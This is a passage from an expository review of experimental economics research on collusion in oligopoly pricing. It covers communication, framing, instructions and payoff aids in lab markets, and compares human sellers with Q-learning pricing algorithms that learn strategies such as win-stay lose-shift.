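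Sellers also used chat to repair agreements. In one duopoly, a seller undercut in round 5, apologised, and offered to make it even by charging 100 next time while the other charged 99. Across all market sizes, Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which someone broke a common price of 100 by charging 99. In eight of them, the market price did not fall further in the next round. Duopolies that had dropped below 99 returned to 100 in the following round 19% of the time, compared with 1% for groups of eight.

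Threats were rare and often not carried out. One group of eight charged 100 for twelve rounds before a seller cut to 99. Another member threatened a price war, but the group agreed to go back to 100, and the same thing happened after further undercutting in each of the next two rounds. Two members eventually charged zero, but too late to restore the price of 100, and the average price over the last seven rounds was 38.

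In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) had participants play a pricing game followed by a coordination game in which they could punish cheating. Credible threats made before play did most to promote collusion, and promises also helped. The chance to talk again after cheating helped sellers collude too, although some theorists had expected it to undermine collusion by letting sellers talk their way out of a punishment. These results are compatible with Fonseca and Normann's, which concern how often sellers made threats rather than how well the threats worked.

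### Explicit and vague messages

Firms that fear prosecution may talk without mentioning prices. Andres and Bruttel (2024), in *Communicating Cartel Intentions*, tested whether such talk works, using 151 pairs of sellers who chose whole-number prices from 0 to 10. After ten silent rounds, and before ten more, each seller said whether it wanted to chat. Some pairs could chat for five minutes only if both sellers wanted to, and they then risked a fine just for chatting. For the other pairs, the chat window always opened, and the fine depended on what they wrote and charged. A third participant acted as the competition authority.

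A clustering program sorted the conversations by vocabulary into 39 explicit and 35 indirect ones. In the explicit conversations, sellers used words such as "agreement" and "profit" along with specific numbers. The indirect ones contained more smileys and general words such as "high". All 14 conversations were explicit when chatting was itself punishable, while 35 of 60 were indirect when the fine depended on the content. In an earlier chat experiment, Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2023, *How communication makes the difference between a cartel and tacit collusion*) likewise found that the risk of sanctions made sellers less explicit, and that collusion was harder to reach and sustain without an explicit agreement.

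Indirect conversation raised the average posted price by 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero, in a regression that controls for whether both sellers had wanted to chat and whether they knew it. Explicit conversation raised the price by a further 1.7. However, sellers chose their own words, so the more cooperative pairs may also have been the more explicit ones.

The experiment provides better evidence on trust, because Andres and Bruttel varied whether sellers saw each other's answer about wanting to chat. For some pairs, the chat window opened regardless of their answers. When at least one seller in such a pair had declined, the average price was 7.3 if the answers stayed hidden and 5.2 if the sellers saw them. Pairs who saw a refusal and could not chat averaged 5.5, so chatting did not raise prices when sellers had reason to doubt that the other wanted to cooperate. When both had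 wanted to chat and knew it, prices averaged about 9.

### Announcing prices without discussing them

Sellers who can only announce prices can propose a price but can't explain it, offer reassurance or settle a dispute. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016), in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, compared how students at Chapman University in California set prices when they could not communicate, could announce prices, or could chat. In the announcement version, each seller could state a price before every round but didn't have to charge it. Different pairs played each version, so the effect of chat can't come from earlier practice without communication.

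At a price of p, buyers wanted 150 − p units. Each seller could make a few units at a cost of 10 each and the rest at 54 each, so the competitive price was 54 or 55 and the monopoly price was 102. In some duopolies, one seller had more of the cheap units than the other. Pairs stayed together for at least 40 rounds, and the table covers rounds 21 to 40.

| Duopolies | Silence | Announcements | Chat |
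|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, average price | 69.5 | 79.5 | 98.9 |
| Equal costs, rounds with identical prices above 55 | 18% | 45% | 92% |
| Unequal costs, average price | 63.0 | 70.6 | 99.5 |
| Unequal costs, rounds with identical prices above 55 | 9% | 15% | 55% |

The index for sellers with equal costs, measured from 55, was 31% without communication, 52% with announcements and 93% with chat. The chat figure is almost the same as in Exeter, although costs and demand differed.

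Results with announcements varied widely across the twelve equal-cost pairs. Five charged identical prices near the monopoly level, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. Because of this variation, the average increase over silence is not statistically significant. Some pairs apparently needed only to know which price the other seller proposed, while others needed more reassurance.

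When sellers had unequal costs, announcements reliably raised the average price but produced few stable arrangements. Harrington and colleagues suggest that sellers with equal costs have an obvious solution, which is to charge the same price and split the buyers equally, whereas sellers with unequal costs may also need to negotiate how to divide the sales. With chat, seven of the twelve pairs with unequal costs settled on a common price near 102, and three more found other arrangements. One of these three pairs took turns selling at about 145, far above the monopoly price. Without that pair, the average price with chat would be about 95.

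Announcements did not help sellers in groups of three or four, whose prices stayed below 60. When four sellers could chat, their prices averaged 93. In a duopoly, a seller only has to convince one rival that it will charge a high price. With three sellers, each rival must also believe that the other rival is convinced.

In earlier experiments with announcements, prices often rose at first, but the increase later faded, according to the review by Harrington and colleagues. A 2009 working paper by Kühn and Cooper reports a similar pattern when messages were restricted so that participants could not describe how they would respond to cheating. Collusion rose briefly and then collapsed. With free chat, it declined at first but later recovered.

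### After the chat ends

Fonseca and Normann reversed the order of the phases for six groups of four sellers, who could chat first and then had to stay silent. The average price was 89 with chat and 67 afterwards, compared with 6 in groups of four that had never talked. Prices drifted down during the silent phase, so a longer game might have shown a smaller effect. They did not test this order with duopolies.

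This persistence could lead courts to underestimate the damages that cartels owe. In these markets, comparing the cartel price with the price after the cartel ended gives an overcharge of 22, while comparing it with the price in groups that had never talked gives 83.

Chowdhury and Crede (2020) also found tacit collusion after cartels ended, especially where the cartel had been successful. The effect disappeared when participants moved on to new rivals. The participants presumably still knew which price was most profitable, so the collusion had probably depended on their trust in the former rival.

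### Binding agreements in another market

In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues (2024) asked whether cooperation in one market can raise prices in another that the sellers never discuss. Governments allow some cooperation between sellers, for instance in export cartels. In each round, participants in Amsterdam chose a price from 102 to 110 in market A, then one from 52 to 70 in market B. Each market had identical goods and a single buyer.

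In one version, sellers could agree on a price in market A. They proposed price ranges until the ranges overlapped at a single price, which the computer then imposed. They nearly always agreed on 110. They could not communicate about market B, and the two markets' price scales did not overlap, which made it harder to send hints. The table shows the average price in market B.

| Sellers | No agreements in market A | Binding agreements in market A |
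|---|---|---|
| Two, with a new rival each round | 53.5 | 55.3 |
| Three, with new rivals each round | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| Two, with the same rival throughout | 60.2 | 60.5 |

Only the duopolies with changing rivals showed a statistically significant spillover. Their index in market B, measured from 52, rose from 8% to 18%, and the share of rounds with a price above 52 rose from 40% to 63%. The effect is small but notable, because these sellers had not talked about market B and had no continuing relationship.

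Two more treatments tested what the spillover depends on. In one, the agreements in market A were not binding. Pairs reached an agreement 97% of the time but kept to only 4% of them, and prices in market B did not rise. In the other, agreements were binding, but sellers faced a different rival in market B. The price there averaged 54.1, not reliably different from the 53.5 without agreements. Hinloopen and colleagues conclude that the spillover requires both a binding agreement and the same rival in the two markets. The evidence for the second condition is weaker, because 54.1 is also not reliably below the 55.3 when sellers faced the same rival.

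Their explanation is reciprocity. Suppose both sellers charge 54 in market B, where the cost is 50, so each earns 2. A seller who cuts to 53 earns 3 and leaves the other with nothing. If the seller dislikes being ahead, and each unit of the lead feels like losing β, undercutting is worth 3 − 3β. Charging 54 is then at least as good when β is 1/3 or more. In the model, a seller minds being ahead less if the rival charged a low price in market A, which a binding agreement at 110 prevents. Hinloopen and colleagues estimated β from how participants divided money with another person. Among those with a positive estimate, the median was 0.34, and the quarter with the lowest values showed no spillover.

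Pairs who kept the same rival gained nothing in market B from binding agreements in market A. Hinloopen and colleagues had expected a weaker effect for these pairs, because repetition already allows them to cooperate. A binding agreement also gives sellers no chance to prove that they would keep a voluntary one. By contrast, Suetens (2008), in *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, found that duopoly prices moved closer to the collusive level when sellers could sign binding research contracts.

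Without any agreements, the Amsterdam sellers who kept the same rival reached an index of 48% in market A, similar to the 50% in Exeter. But they sold at the top price of 110 in 38% of rounds, while the silent Exeter pairs never sold at 100. This difference is more likely to come from the Amsterdam sellers having only nine prices to choose from than from a weaker temptation to undercut. Cutting the price from 110 to 109 raised a seller's profit by 80%, so undercutting was almost as tempting as in Exeter.

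## Experiments on framing and instructions

Experimenters can describe the same payoffs in a pricing game in very different words. They may tell participants that they run competing firms, or simply tell them to pick a number. Economists call this wording and story the frame. Instructions can also include a goal, a profit table or calculator, and practice or advice. None of this changes what a seller earns at a given pair of prices, so in theory it should not affect someone who understands the payoffs and cares only about money.

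Nearly all oligopoly experiments present the game as a business situation. *Framing and repeated competition* (Masiliūnas and Nax, 2020) notes that most other economic experiments use neutral or mildly cooperative wording. Participants in those experiments tend to be more generous than the Nash equilibrium predicts, while oligopoly experiments with large groups or changing rivals often produce fiercer competition than it predicts. The wording could partly explain this difference. Engel's meta-analysis excluded games without a market frame, so its averages describe market-framed play.

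### The same payoffs in two frames

Masiliūnas and Nax recruited 288 people at ETH Zurich to play one of three two-player games in one of two frames. In each round, a participant chose a whole number from 0 to 1,000, and higher numbers were more competitive. In all three games, joint profit was highest when both players chose 0, which earned each player 1,500 units. Each player earned 1,250 units when both made the Nash choice of 250, and 1,000 units when both made the relative-profit-maximising choice of 500.

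The games differed in a player's best reply to the other player's choice, x. In the game of strategic complements, which resembles price competition between differentiated products, the best reply was 187.5 + x/4. In the game of strategic substitutes, which resembles quantity competition, it was 312.5 − x/4. The third game was a contest in which two players divided a prize of 1,000 in proportion to their spending.

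In the abstract frame, participants chose an "action" and faced an "other participant". In the economic frame for complements and substitutes, they chose a "quantity produced" and faced a "competitor". In the contest, they bought "contest tokens" for a share of the "prize". Everyone had a payoff table and a calculator. Participants played 20 rounds, each with a new partner drawn from their group of four. Each version had 12 independent groups. Masiliūnas and Nax changed the partners because attempts to collude with a fixed partner could have hidden the frame's effect on competitive behaviour.

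The table shows the average choices and the collusion index, measured from the Nash choice.

| Game | Economic frame | Abstract frame | Index, economic | Index, abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic complements | 322 | 201 | −29% | 20% |
| Contest | 249 | 214 | 0% | 14% |
| Strategic substitutes | 251 | 238 | 0% | 5% |

The economic frame raised the average choice by 60% with complements, 16% in the contest and 6% with substitutes. Only the first two differences are statistically significant. Masiliūnas and Nax cite a survey that found framing effects of 6% to 12% in four other well-known types of game, but the 60% figure depends on where the scale starts. On the collusion index, the same difference is about 48 points. If both players chose the average number for their frame, each would earn 1,178 units in the economic frame and 1,299 in the abstract one, a difference worth 1.21 francs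 for each round that counted for payment.

Most participants in the complements game stayed nearest to the Nash choice in both frames. The frame mainly affected whether the remaining third of choices were nearest to 500 or to 0. In the economic frame, 29% of choices were nearest to 500 and 7% were nearest to 0, compared with 8% and 24% in the abstract frame.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

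An economic frame could make people more competitive by changing their preferences or their beliefs. They might enjoy beating somebody described as a competitor, or they might expect a competitor to be aggressive. Comparing complements with substitutes helps separate these explanations, because the best replies to an aggressive rival are opposite in the two games. The table gives the best choice for a player who would otherwise choose 250, calculated from the payoff formulas.

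| What changes | Best choice with complements | Best choice with substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| The player expects the rival to choose 500 instead of 250 | 313 | 188 |
| The player values each unit the rival loses at 0.2 units of own profit | 318 | 346 |

If the frame worked only through preferences, it would raise choices in both games. If it worked only through beliefs, it would raise them with complements and lower them with substitutes.

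The results were in between, since the effect with substitutes was close to zero instead of negative. Masiliūnas and Nax therefore estimated a model with both channels, in which each player puts some weight on the rival's payoff and has a belief about the weight the rival puts on theirs. In the economic frame, the best-fitting values were −0.08 for the player's own weight and −0.74 for the weight expected of the rival. In the abstract frame, they were 0.08 and 0.17. Participants in the economic frame thus appeared to be only slightly spiteful but to expect a very spiteful rival. With these weights, the payoff formulas give choices of 324 with complements and 250 with substitutes, close to the observed 322 and 251.

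The case for beliefs is weaker than those weights suggest. The root-mean-square error was 140.2 for the model with both channels, 144.1 for beliefs alone and 143.4 for preferences alone, so neither explanation alone fits clearly better than the other. The model also assumes that people care equally about kind and spiteful rivals. If people return kindness and spite strongly enough, the two games no longer separate beliefs from preferences. Masiliūnas and Nax did not ask participants what they expected, partly because asking can change how people play.

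### Why the effect fades

The gap between the frames narrowed with experience. With complements, average choices differed by 166 in the first five rounds and by 98 at the end. In the contest, the difference fell from 52 to 19 and was no longer statistically significant. A natural explanation is that the frames changed how aggressively participants expected others to play, and participants revised those expectations as they saw how others played. If the frames had instead changed participants' taste for winning, nothing in the game would have corrected it.

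Masiliūnas and Nax built this idea into a second model, in which participants start with a belief about the rival's choice and update it after every round. Their estimates for the complements game imply that the initial belief accounts for half of a participant's expectation in the second round, 18% in the third and about 5% in the fourth. These estimates are imprecise, and the estimated initial belief in the economic frame is hard to take literally because it is 1,000, the highest possible choice.

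If initial beliefs fade this quickly, they can't account for a gap of 98 at the end of the game. In the second model, the lasting part of the effect comes from preferences. Participants put a weight of −0.09 on the other player's payoff in the economic frame and 0.24 in the abstract one. Beliefs seem to explain much of the early effect, and preferences may explain what remains after 20 rounds.

### Four stories for a Bertrand duopoly

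The economic frame in the complements game described participants' choice as a quantity, so they never set a price. In *Conditioning competitive behaviour in experimental Bertrand markets through contextual frames*, Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero-Cosano (2023) tested four frames in an actual Bertrand duopoly, again with changing rivals. One was the standard market story. Another was abstract and based on the beauty contest, a game in which players try to anticipate one another's numbers. The other two presented the game as getting access to a river and as taking money from a fund.

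Participants given the fund frame started closer to the theoretical prediction than those given the other three frames, who took some rounds to get as close. During those rounds, prices fell faster in the market frame, which Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero-Cosano attribute to how participants reacted to past market prices. By the end, the differences between the frames had disappeared.

The Zurich and Málaga experiments both show that frames matter most early on and that market language can make play more competitive than abstract language does. But the story with the strongest initial effect in Málaga was about a fund, not a market. Comparing only economic and abstract wording therefore misses some of the effects a story can have, and an experimenter could easily guess wrong about which story will lower prices.

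### Quantity setters and the prisoner's dilemma

Abstract wording had the opposite effect in quantity-setting duopolies. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) compared an economic with an abstract frame in Cournot markets with fixed groups. Duopolies were more competitive in the abstract frame, while the frame made no significant difference with five sellers. The duopoly result could arise because the economic frame led sellers to expect a more aggressive rival, since a quantity setter with that expectation does best to produce less.

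The effect was small, however. Sonntag and Zizzo (2014) report in *Institutional Authority and Collusion* that average quantities differed by only one unit, in a market where two sellers together produce 66 units at the Nash equilibrium and 49.5 when they collude. Masiliūnas and Nax found no significant effect in their game of strategic substitutes. One small difference is weak evidence that business language generally helps quantity setters collude.

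A prisoner's dilemma experiment provides stronger evidence that market wording reduces cooperation. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does “clean” really mean?*, had 809 Americans play the game once online. If both players cooperated, each earned 20 cents. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the defector earned 28 cents in one version of the game and 36 in the other. Some participants read neutral instructions. Others read that they were on a team with the other player, that the two could jointly protect themselves against losses, or that they were competing by setting prices in a market. The table shows how many cooperated in each condition, as calculated from the regression estimates.

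| Frame | Defecting on a cooperator pays 28 cents | Defecting on a cooperator pays 36 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% |
| Team | 73% | 48% |
| Protection against losses | 77% | 39% |
| Price competition | 57% | 39% |

The price-competition frame lowered cooperation by about 15 to 17 points compared with neutral wording. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the neutral and team frames. Engel and Rand conclude that people who are given no frame supply their own, usually a cooperative one.

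An abstract frame may therefore not be a neutral baseline. If so, the Zurich experiment compared a competitive story supplied by the experimenters with a cooperative one that participants came up with themselves. This fits the mildly generous preferences and beliefs estimated for the abstract frame. However, the prisoner's dilemma result is a limited guide to pricing, because participants made a single choice between two options for a few cents and could not punish the other player or build trust.

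### Frames in fixed pairs

The Zurich and Málaga experiments reveal little about collusion between two sellers who meet repeatedly, because participants in both changed rivals. Only 3 of 72 groups in Zurich colluded fully, all in the abstract frame, and Masiliūnas and Nax rightly draw no conclusion from so few cases. Huck and colleagues kept the same sellers together, but those sellers chose quantities. Werner, Orland, and Fonseca and Normann measured human prices in fixed pairs of price setters, but no published experiment appears to have compared a market frame with an abstract one in that setting.

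The effect of a frame could last longer in fixed pairs. In the sixty-buyer game, pairs that started with low prices seemed to have trouble raising them later. If a business story makes sellers expect aggression and open with a low price, that price could persist even after they stop expecting aggression. But sellers in a fixed pair also have more reason to try a high price regardless of the frame, and they can learn about one rival faster than about a changing group.

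Masiliūnas and Nax suggest that strategic complements strengthen whichever tendency is already present, whether towards collusion or competition. In a fixed pair, when one seller moves towards collusion, the other has a reason to follow. Collusion is difficult among strangers, so players are more likely to follow each other towards competition. This could explain why, in the economic frame, their participants were less cooperative with complements than with substitutes, the reverse of what Suetens and Potters found when they compared price and quantity games. In the abstract frame, cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require running the same game with both fixed and changing partners.

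### Winning, earning and following a request

Instructions can also influence what participants try to achieve. Jiménez-Jiménez and Rodero-Cosano (2015), in *The effect of priming in a Bertrand competition game*, slightly changed the instructions for a Bertrand duopoly. One version stressed the rule for winning the market, another stressed how much the winner would earn, and a third stressed neither. Both features belong to any standard Bertrand duopoly, so only the emphasis differed.

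Stressing the winning rule significantly reduced market prices from the start. Stressing the winner's earnings kept prices high for longer than in the version without emphasis. Both effects faded over time. A participant who thinks mainly about winning has something like the relative-profit motive, while one who thinks about earnings can more easily see that winning at a low price earns little.

A more direct way to set a goal is to ask for a particular outcome. Sonntag and Zizzo did this in Cournot markets with two or four sellers, who stayed together for 24 rounds. After the ordinary instructions, the experimenters told participants they were free to produce any amount but asked them to produce a specific one. In the duopolies, the requested amount was 24.8 units each, the collusive quantity, while the Nash quantity was 33. Participants saw one reminder, halfway through.

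Sonntag and Zizzo varied the request to find out why it might work. In some markets, participants knew that everyone had received the same request, which could help them coordinate. In others, the request was private. In another version, they privately asked each participant to produce less than the Nash quantity, without naming the collusive quantity. If the request worked only by giving sellers a shared target, the private versions should have had little effect.

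The requests reduced output, and they worked equally well with two and four sellers. Keeping the request private did not significantly reduce collusion, and the vaguer request to produce less also worked. Sonntag and Zizzo conclude that participants were deferring to the experimenter. They see a parallel with companies whose senior managers drop hints but leave the decisions to middle managers.

If participants go along with one sentence and a reminder, participants in other experiments may also respond to hints that an experimenter gives by accident. Their prices would then partly reflect what they think the experimenter wants. Researchers who instruct a language model through a prompt face a similar difficulty.

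### Payoff tables and calculators

A payoff table shows a seller's profit for every combination of its own choice and its rivals' choices. It adds no information if participants already have the profit formula, but it saves them the arithmetic. *The effect of payoff tables on experimental oligopoly behavior* (Gürerk and Selten, 2011) tested the effect of such a table with 180 students in Cournot markets that lasted 100 rounds. Production was free, and the price was 60 minus total output. Everyone had the formula, and half of the markets also had the table. Groups stayed together throughout and saw each seller's quantity and profit after every round.

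A table could make play more or less collusive, because participants can use it to find either the collusive quantities or the best reply to a rival. At first, it mostly increased collusion. Over the first five rounds, 49% of individual choices were nearest to the collusive quantity with a table, compared with 29% without one. In duopolies, output during the first ten rounds was about 10% lower with a table.

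The duopolies without tables later caught up. The next table shows how many of the ten markets of each kind had an average output nearest to the collusive level in rounds 61 to 90.

| Sellers | Collusive markets with a payoff table | Collusive markets without one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |

The difference lasted in markets with three sellers, where output over the whole experiment was 20% lower with a table. But the samples are small. The ten duopolies with a table all took part in one session and the ten without a table in another, so a difference between the sessions could look like an effect of the table.

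Participants rarely chose the exact best reply, doing so in 8% of possible cases with the table and 7% without it. They more often chose the quantity that would bring total output to the monopoly level if the others repeated their last choices. They did so in 37% of possible cases with the table and 29% without it, but in duopolies the figures were almost the same, at 39% and 38%. Apparently, two sellers who see each other's output don't need much help from a table to find the collusive quantity.

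A profit calculator gives the same information as a profit table, but one combination at a time. Requate and Waichman (2010) found in *A profit table or a profit calculator?* that Cournot duopolies behaved the same with either aid. When they added an option that calculated the best response, output tended to rise to the Nash level and tacit collusion became less common. This suggests that behavior depends on what an aid makes easy to find. A table shows the high profits from joint restraint beside the gains from exploiting a rival, while a best-response option directly gives the output that exploits the rival's restraint.

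A similar option might lower prices in a Bertrand duopoly too, by encouraging sellers to undercut each other. The calculator in Huck et al.'s price-setting markets had this option, but with four sellers there was little collusion for it to reduce.

Payoff tables don't make people more cooperative in every game. Gürerk and Selten cite an experiment by Charness, Fréchette and Kagel in which some participants acted as firms and offered wages, while others acted as workers and chose how much effort to make. Both wages and effort were lower when participants had a payoff table. Gürerk and Selten suggest that a table may draw attention to the inequality in such an unequal game, whereas in a symmetric market it shows that everyone could gain. Most laboratory duopolies are symmetric, so Gürerk and Selten's own finding is more relevant to them. It implies that an aid such as a payoff table matters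 most in short experiments or complicated markets, and should matter little in the sixty-buyer game, where participants have only a few profits to compare.

### Practice and advice

Practice can partly substitute for a payoff table, since the Cournot duopolies without tables learned to collude just by playing. It can also introduce participants to a particular way of playing. This may have happened in the baseline of Normann and colleagues, where everyone first practised against a collusive algorithm.

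Advice seems to have less effect, at least when it accompanies a request. In one version of their experiment, Sonntag and Zizzo told participants that the requested quantity would maximize the sellers' total profit and that they could check this with the calculator. Sonntag and Zizzo had expected this explanation to increase compliance, but the request worked without it. Every participant who read the explanation also read the request, so the experiment didn't test advice by itself.

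Advice and practice may also reduce confusion, which can look like cooperation. Before the prisoner's dilemma, Engel and Rand asked participants which choices would maximise each player's earnings, and 39% got at least one answer wrong. Their odds of cooperating were nearly twice those of the other participants. The price-competition frame still had an effect when they were excluded, so confusion does not explain that result.

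A better understanding of a repeated pricing game could lead participants to raise or lower their prices. They may notice that undercutting increases their profit in the current round, or that it loses them more in later rounds than they gain. What they learn from practice depends on their opponent, and against one that always undercuts, they would learn that high prices lose sales.

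## People and Q-learning algorithms in the same pricing game

Werner had Q-learning algorithms play the same sixty-buyer game as the human participants. Two algorithms settled almost exactly on the monopoly price of 4, above the 2.84 that experienced human pairs reached. With three sellers, the algorithms did better than beginners but no better than people with some practice. How far these results apply to other algorithms depends largely on how the algorithms were trained and whom they played against.

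### How a Q-learning algorithm learns to price

A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge of costs, demand or its rival. It keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price it can charge. In Werner's duopolies, the state is the pair of prices from the previous round. With six possible prices, the table has 36 rows and 216 cells, and with three sellers it has 1,296 cells. Each cell contains a Q-value, an estimate of the seller's total discounted profit if it charges that price in that state and chooses the best available price from then on.

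Every round follows the same steps:

1. The algorithm finds the row for last round's prices.
2. It usually picks the price with the highest Q-value in that row, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.
3. It receives its profit and observes the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update mixes the old estimate with the latest experience:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the new state)

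The learning rate α determines how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the discount factor, which Werner set at 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charged 4 in the last round, the rival follows win-stay lose-shift, and the algorithm now tries 3. It earns 180. The rival will respond by charging 1, so the algorithm does best to charge 1 as well, earn 30, and then return to 4, where its discounted profit is 120/(1 − 0.95), or 2,400. If the table already reflects this, the highest Q-value in the new state is 30 + 0.95 × 2,400, or 2,310. Suppose also that the cell for undercutting contains 2,600, a leftover from a time when the rival punished less. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update is

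0.9 × 2,600 + 0.1 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,310) = 2,577.45.

The algorithm's estimate for undercutting is still higher than 2,400, the value of staying at 4. If the other cells stay the same, it takes 21 such updates for the estimate to fall below 2,400. At a learning rate of 0.027, roughly the one in Werner's main comparison, it takes 80 updates. Q-learning is slow because the algorithm needs many visits to each cell.

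The algorithms explore less over time. In round t, they choose a random price with probability e^(−βt), so a smaller β means longer exploration. Werner's main duopoly setting had a β of about 0.00000001, at which the probability falls to one half after 69 million rounds and to 1% after 460 million.

No theorem guarantees that two Q-learning algorithms will converge, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Werner considered training complete once the best price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, which happened in every simulation. The reported prices are averages over the next 1,000 rounds.

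### The study that started the debate

Earlier simulations had produced high prices, but the current debate began with a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*, which examined strategies as well as prices. The two algorithms had no instructions to collude and could not communicate, yet they usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually recovered.

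In an early draft, Calvano and colleagues suggested that algorithms might be better than people at tacit collusion. They cited laboratory studies in which pairs of people priced only slightly above the competitive level and groups of three priced close to it. But the people in those studies played in different markets from the algorithms. The draft also mentions a simulation by Timo Klein in which Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices. Klein acknowledged that these sellers seemed to cooperate less than people in similar settings.

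The logit market in the 2020 study could not settle the matter because it differs too much from the markets in human experiments. Its products are differentiated, so each seller already makes two-thirds of the monopoly profit at the Nash price. Its price range is also a problem. According to *Artificial Collusion*, a critical re-examination of the study by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), the algorithms chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that extends equally far below the Nash price of 1.473 and above the monopoly price of 1.925. Sellers who picked prices at random would therefore have an average price index of 50% and, by the demand formula, a profit gain of about 50%.

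The algorithms' profit gains of 70% to 90% are clearly above that level. But in the sixty-buyer game, random choice produces a market price of only about 1.5, an index of 18%. An index of 50% is therefore a sign of coordination in the sixty-buyer game but could result from chance in the other market.

### Two sellers and three

Werner avoided this problem by using the same buyers, prices and discount factor for people and algorithms. The simulations included 1,000 runs for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. The table shows average market prices. The "selected settings" are the combination that produced the best single algorithm by a criterion explained below.

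| Sellers | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| People, first supergame | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second supergame | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third supergame | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Algorithms, selected settings | 3.975 | 2.26 |
| Algorithms, average of all settings | 3.51 | 1.57 |

With two sellers, the algorithms at the selected settings charged significantly more than people in every supergame. Their index, measured from 1, is 99%. If no pair of algorithms charged 5, their market price must have been exactly 4 in at least 97.5% of rounds. Human pairs in their last supergame could have reached 4 in at most about 71% of rounds, or 61% if their market price never fell below 1.

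With three sellers, the algorithms were significantly ahead only in the first two supergames. In the third, the human average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.98). The 63 participants in these markets formed only seven independent groups, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. Werner also ran sessions with six supergames instead of three. In those sessions, the algorithms kept their lead with two sellers, and with three sellers there was no significant difference in any supergame after the second.

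A third seller lowered the algorithms' average price by 1.72, compared with 0.44 for people in their last supergame, when they were most experienced.

### How the algorithms keep prices high

Werner forced one algorithm in each run to undercut by one unit, then let both follow the rules they had learned. The undercut was unprofitable in 81.4% of the duopoly runs. Nearly all the algorithms responded to undercutting in some way, so in most of the other runs the punishment was apparently too weak to make it unprofitable.

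The most successful duopoly algorithms all learned win-stay lose-shift, a rule in which a player repeats a choice that went well and changes one that went badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund drew attention to the rule in 1993, when it beat other strategies in an evolutionary simulation of that game with occasional mistakes.

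In the pricing game, two sellers with this rule charge 1 for one round after an undercut and then return to 4. Two tit-for-tat players, who copy each other's last move, would keep taking turns undercutting after a single mistake. The rule's ability to recover from undercuts may explain why it emerges during training, when both algorithms often charge random prices. If the rule punished an undercut forever, the two sellers would rarely both charge a high price.

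The rule also has a weakness in this market when the rival always charges 4. After one stray price, a win-stay lose-shift seller drops to 1 and stays there, because the two sellers never charge 1 together. It then earns 60 a round instead of 120, whereas the equivalent behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma profitably exploits a partner who never retaliates.

Across all settings, 34% of duopoly runs ended in some version of win-stay lose-shift, though not always with prices of 4 and 1. The share was 39% at the selected settings, and all of the 100 best runs learned the version with prices of 4 and 1. None of the algorithms learned grim trigger.

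People seldom play win-stay lose-shift. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites human prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the most common strategies are always defecting, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In Bruttel's pricing experiment, people punished and forgave more slowly than a win-stay lose-shift player would.

With three sellers, one round of punishment is too short to deter undercutting. A seller who undercuts a price of 4 earns 180 and then 20 in the punishment round, for a total of 200, while one who stays at 4 earns 80 in each round, for a total of 160. Undercutting is therefore more profitable however patient the seller is. Two rounds of punishment at a price of 1 would be enough at a discount factor of 0.95. But the algorithms' state covers only the previous round, so they can punish for longer only by using different combinations of prices to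 track which round of punishment they are in.

In 53 of the 100 best three-seller runs, the algorithms learned longer punishments, but most of these punishments followed a sequence of prices that occurred in no other run. At the selected settings, 38% of three-seller runs had no punishment, and a seller forced to undercut lost money in only 62.7%. People can remember more than one round, which may have helped experienced participants catch up.

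### Training time, settings and partners

Werner's participants played 53 rounds in total. At the selected duopoly setting, an algorithm still chooses at random 99% of the time after a million rounds. If Werner had measured both people and algorithms after 53 rounds, the algorithms' average price would have been about 1.5, well below people's.

Training Q-learning algorithms in a live market would take years. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) puts the average learning time in the study by Calvano and colleagues at 850,000 rounds. Amazon's interface for sellers allowed at most 30 price changes an hour, and at that rate 850,000 rounds would take more than three years.

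Den Boer and colleagues develop this objection in the later version of *Artificial Collusion*, which *Management Science* published online in June 2026. They argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds account for 99.4% of the total weight, so profits that arrive hundreds of thousands of rounds later are worth practically nothing.

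The usual reply is that a firm would train its algorithm in a simulation before using it, as developers did with programs that play Go. Training would then use computing power instead of reducing the firm's profit. This defence is reasonable if the firm can accurately simulate its market, including how rivals behave. Training in advance also means that Werner compares fully trained algorithms with people who are still learning.

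The choice of settings could favour the algorithms too. Werner scored each algorithm by multiplying its expected profit, averaged over all states, by the share of states in which it had learned the best response to its partner, then used the settings from the best-scoring run. A careful firm might choose settings this way, but the result is not typical of Q-learning.

In an earlier version of the study, Werner reported the algorithms' average price over all settings. With two sellers, it was 3.51, still significantly above the human price in every supergame, and more than 93% of settings produced an average above 3. The algorithms' higher prices in duopolies therefore don't depend on careful selection of settings. With three sellers, the average was only 1.57. Beginners' prices were about the same as that, and experienced people's were significantly higher.

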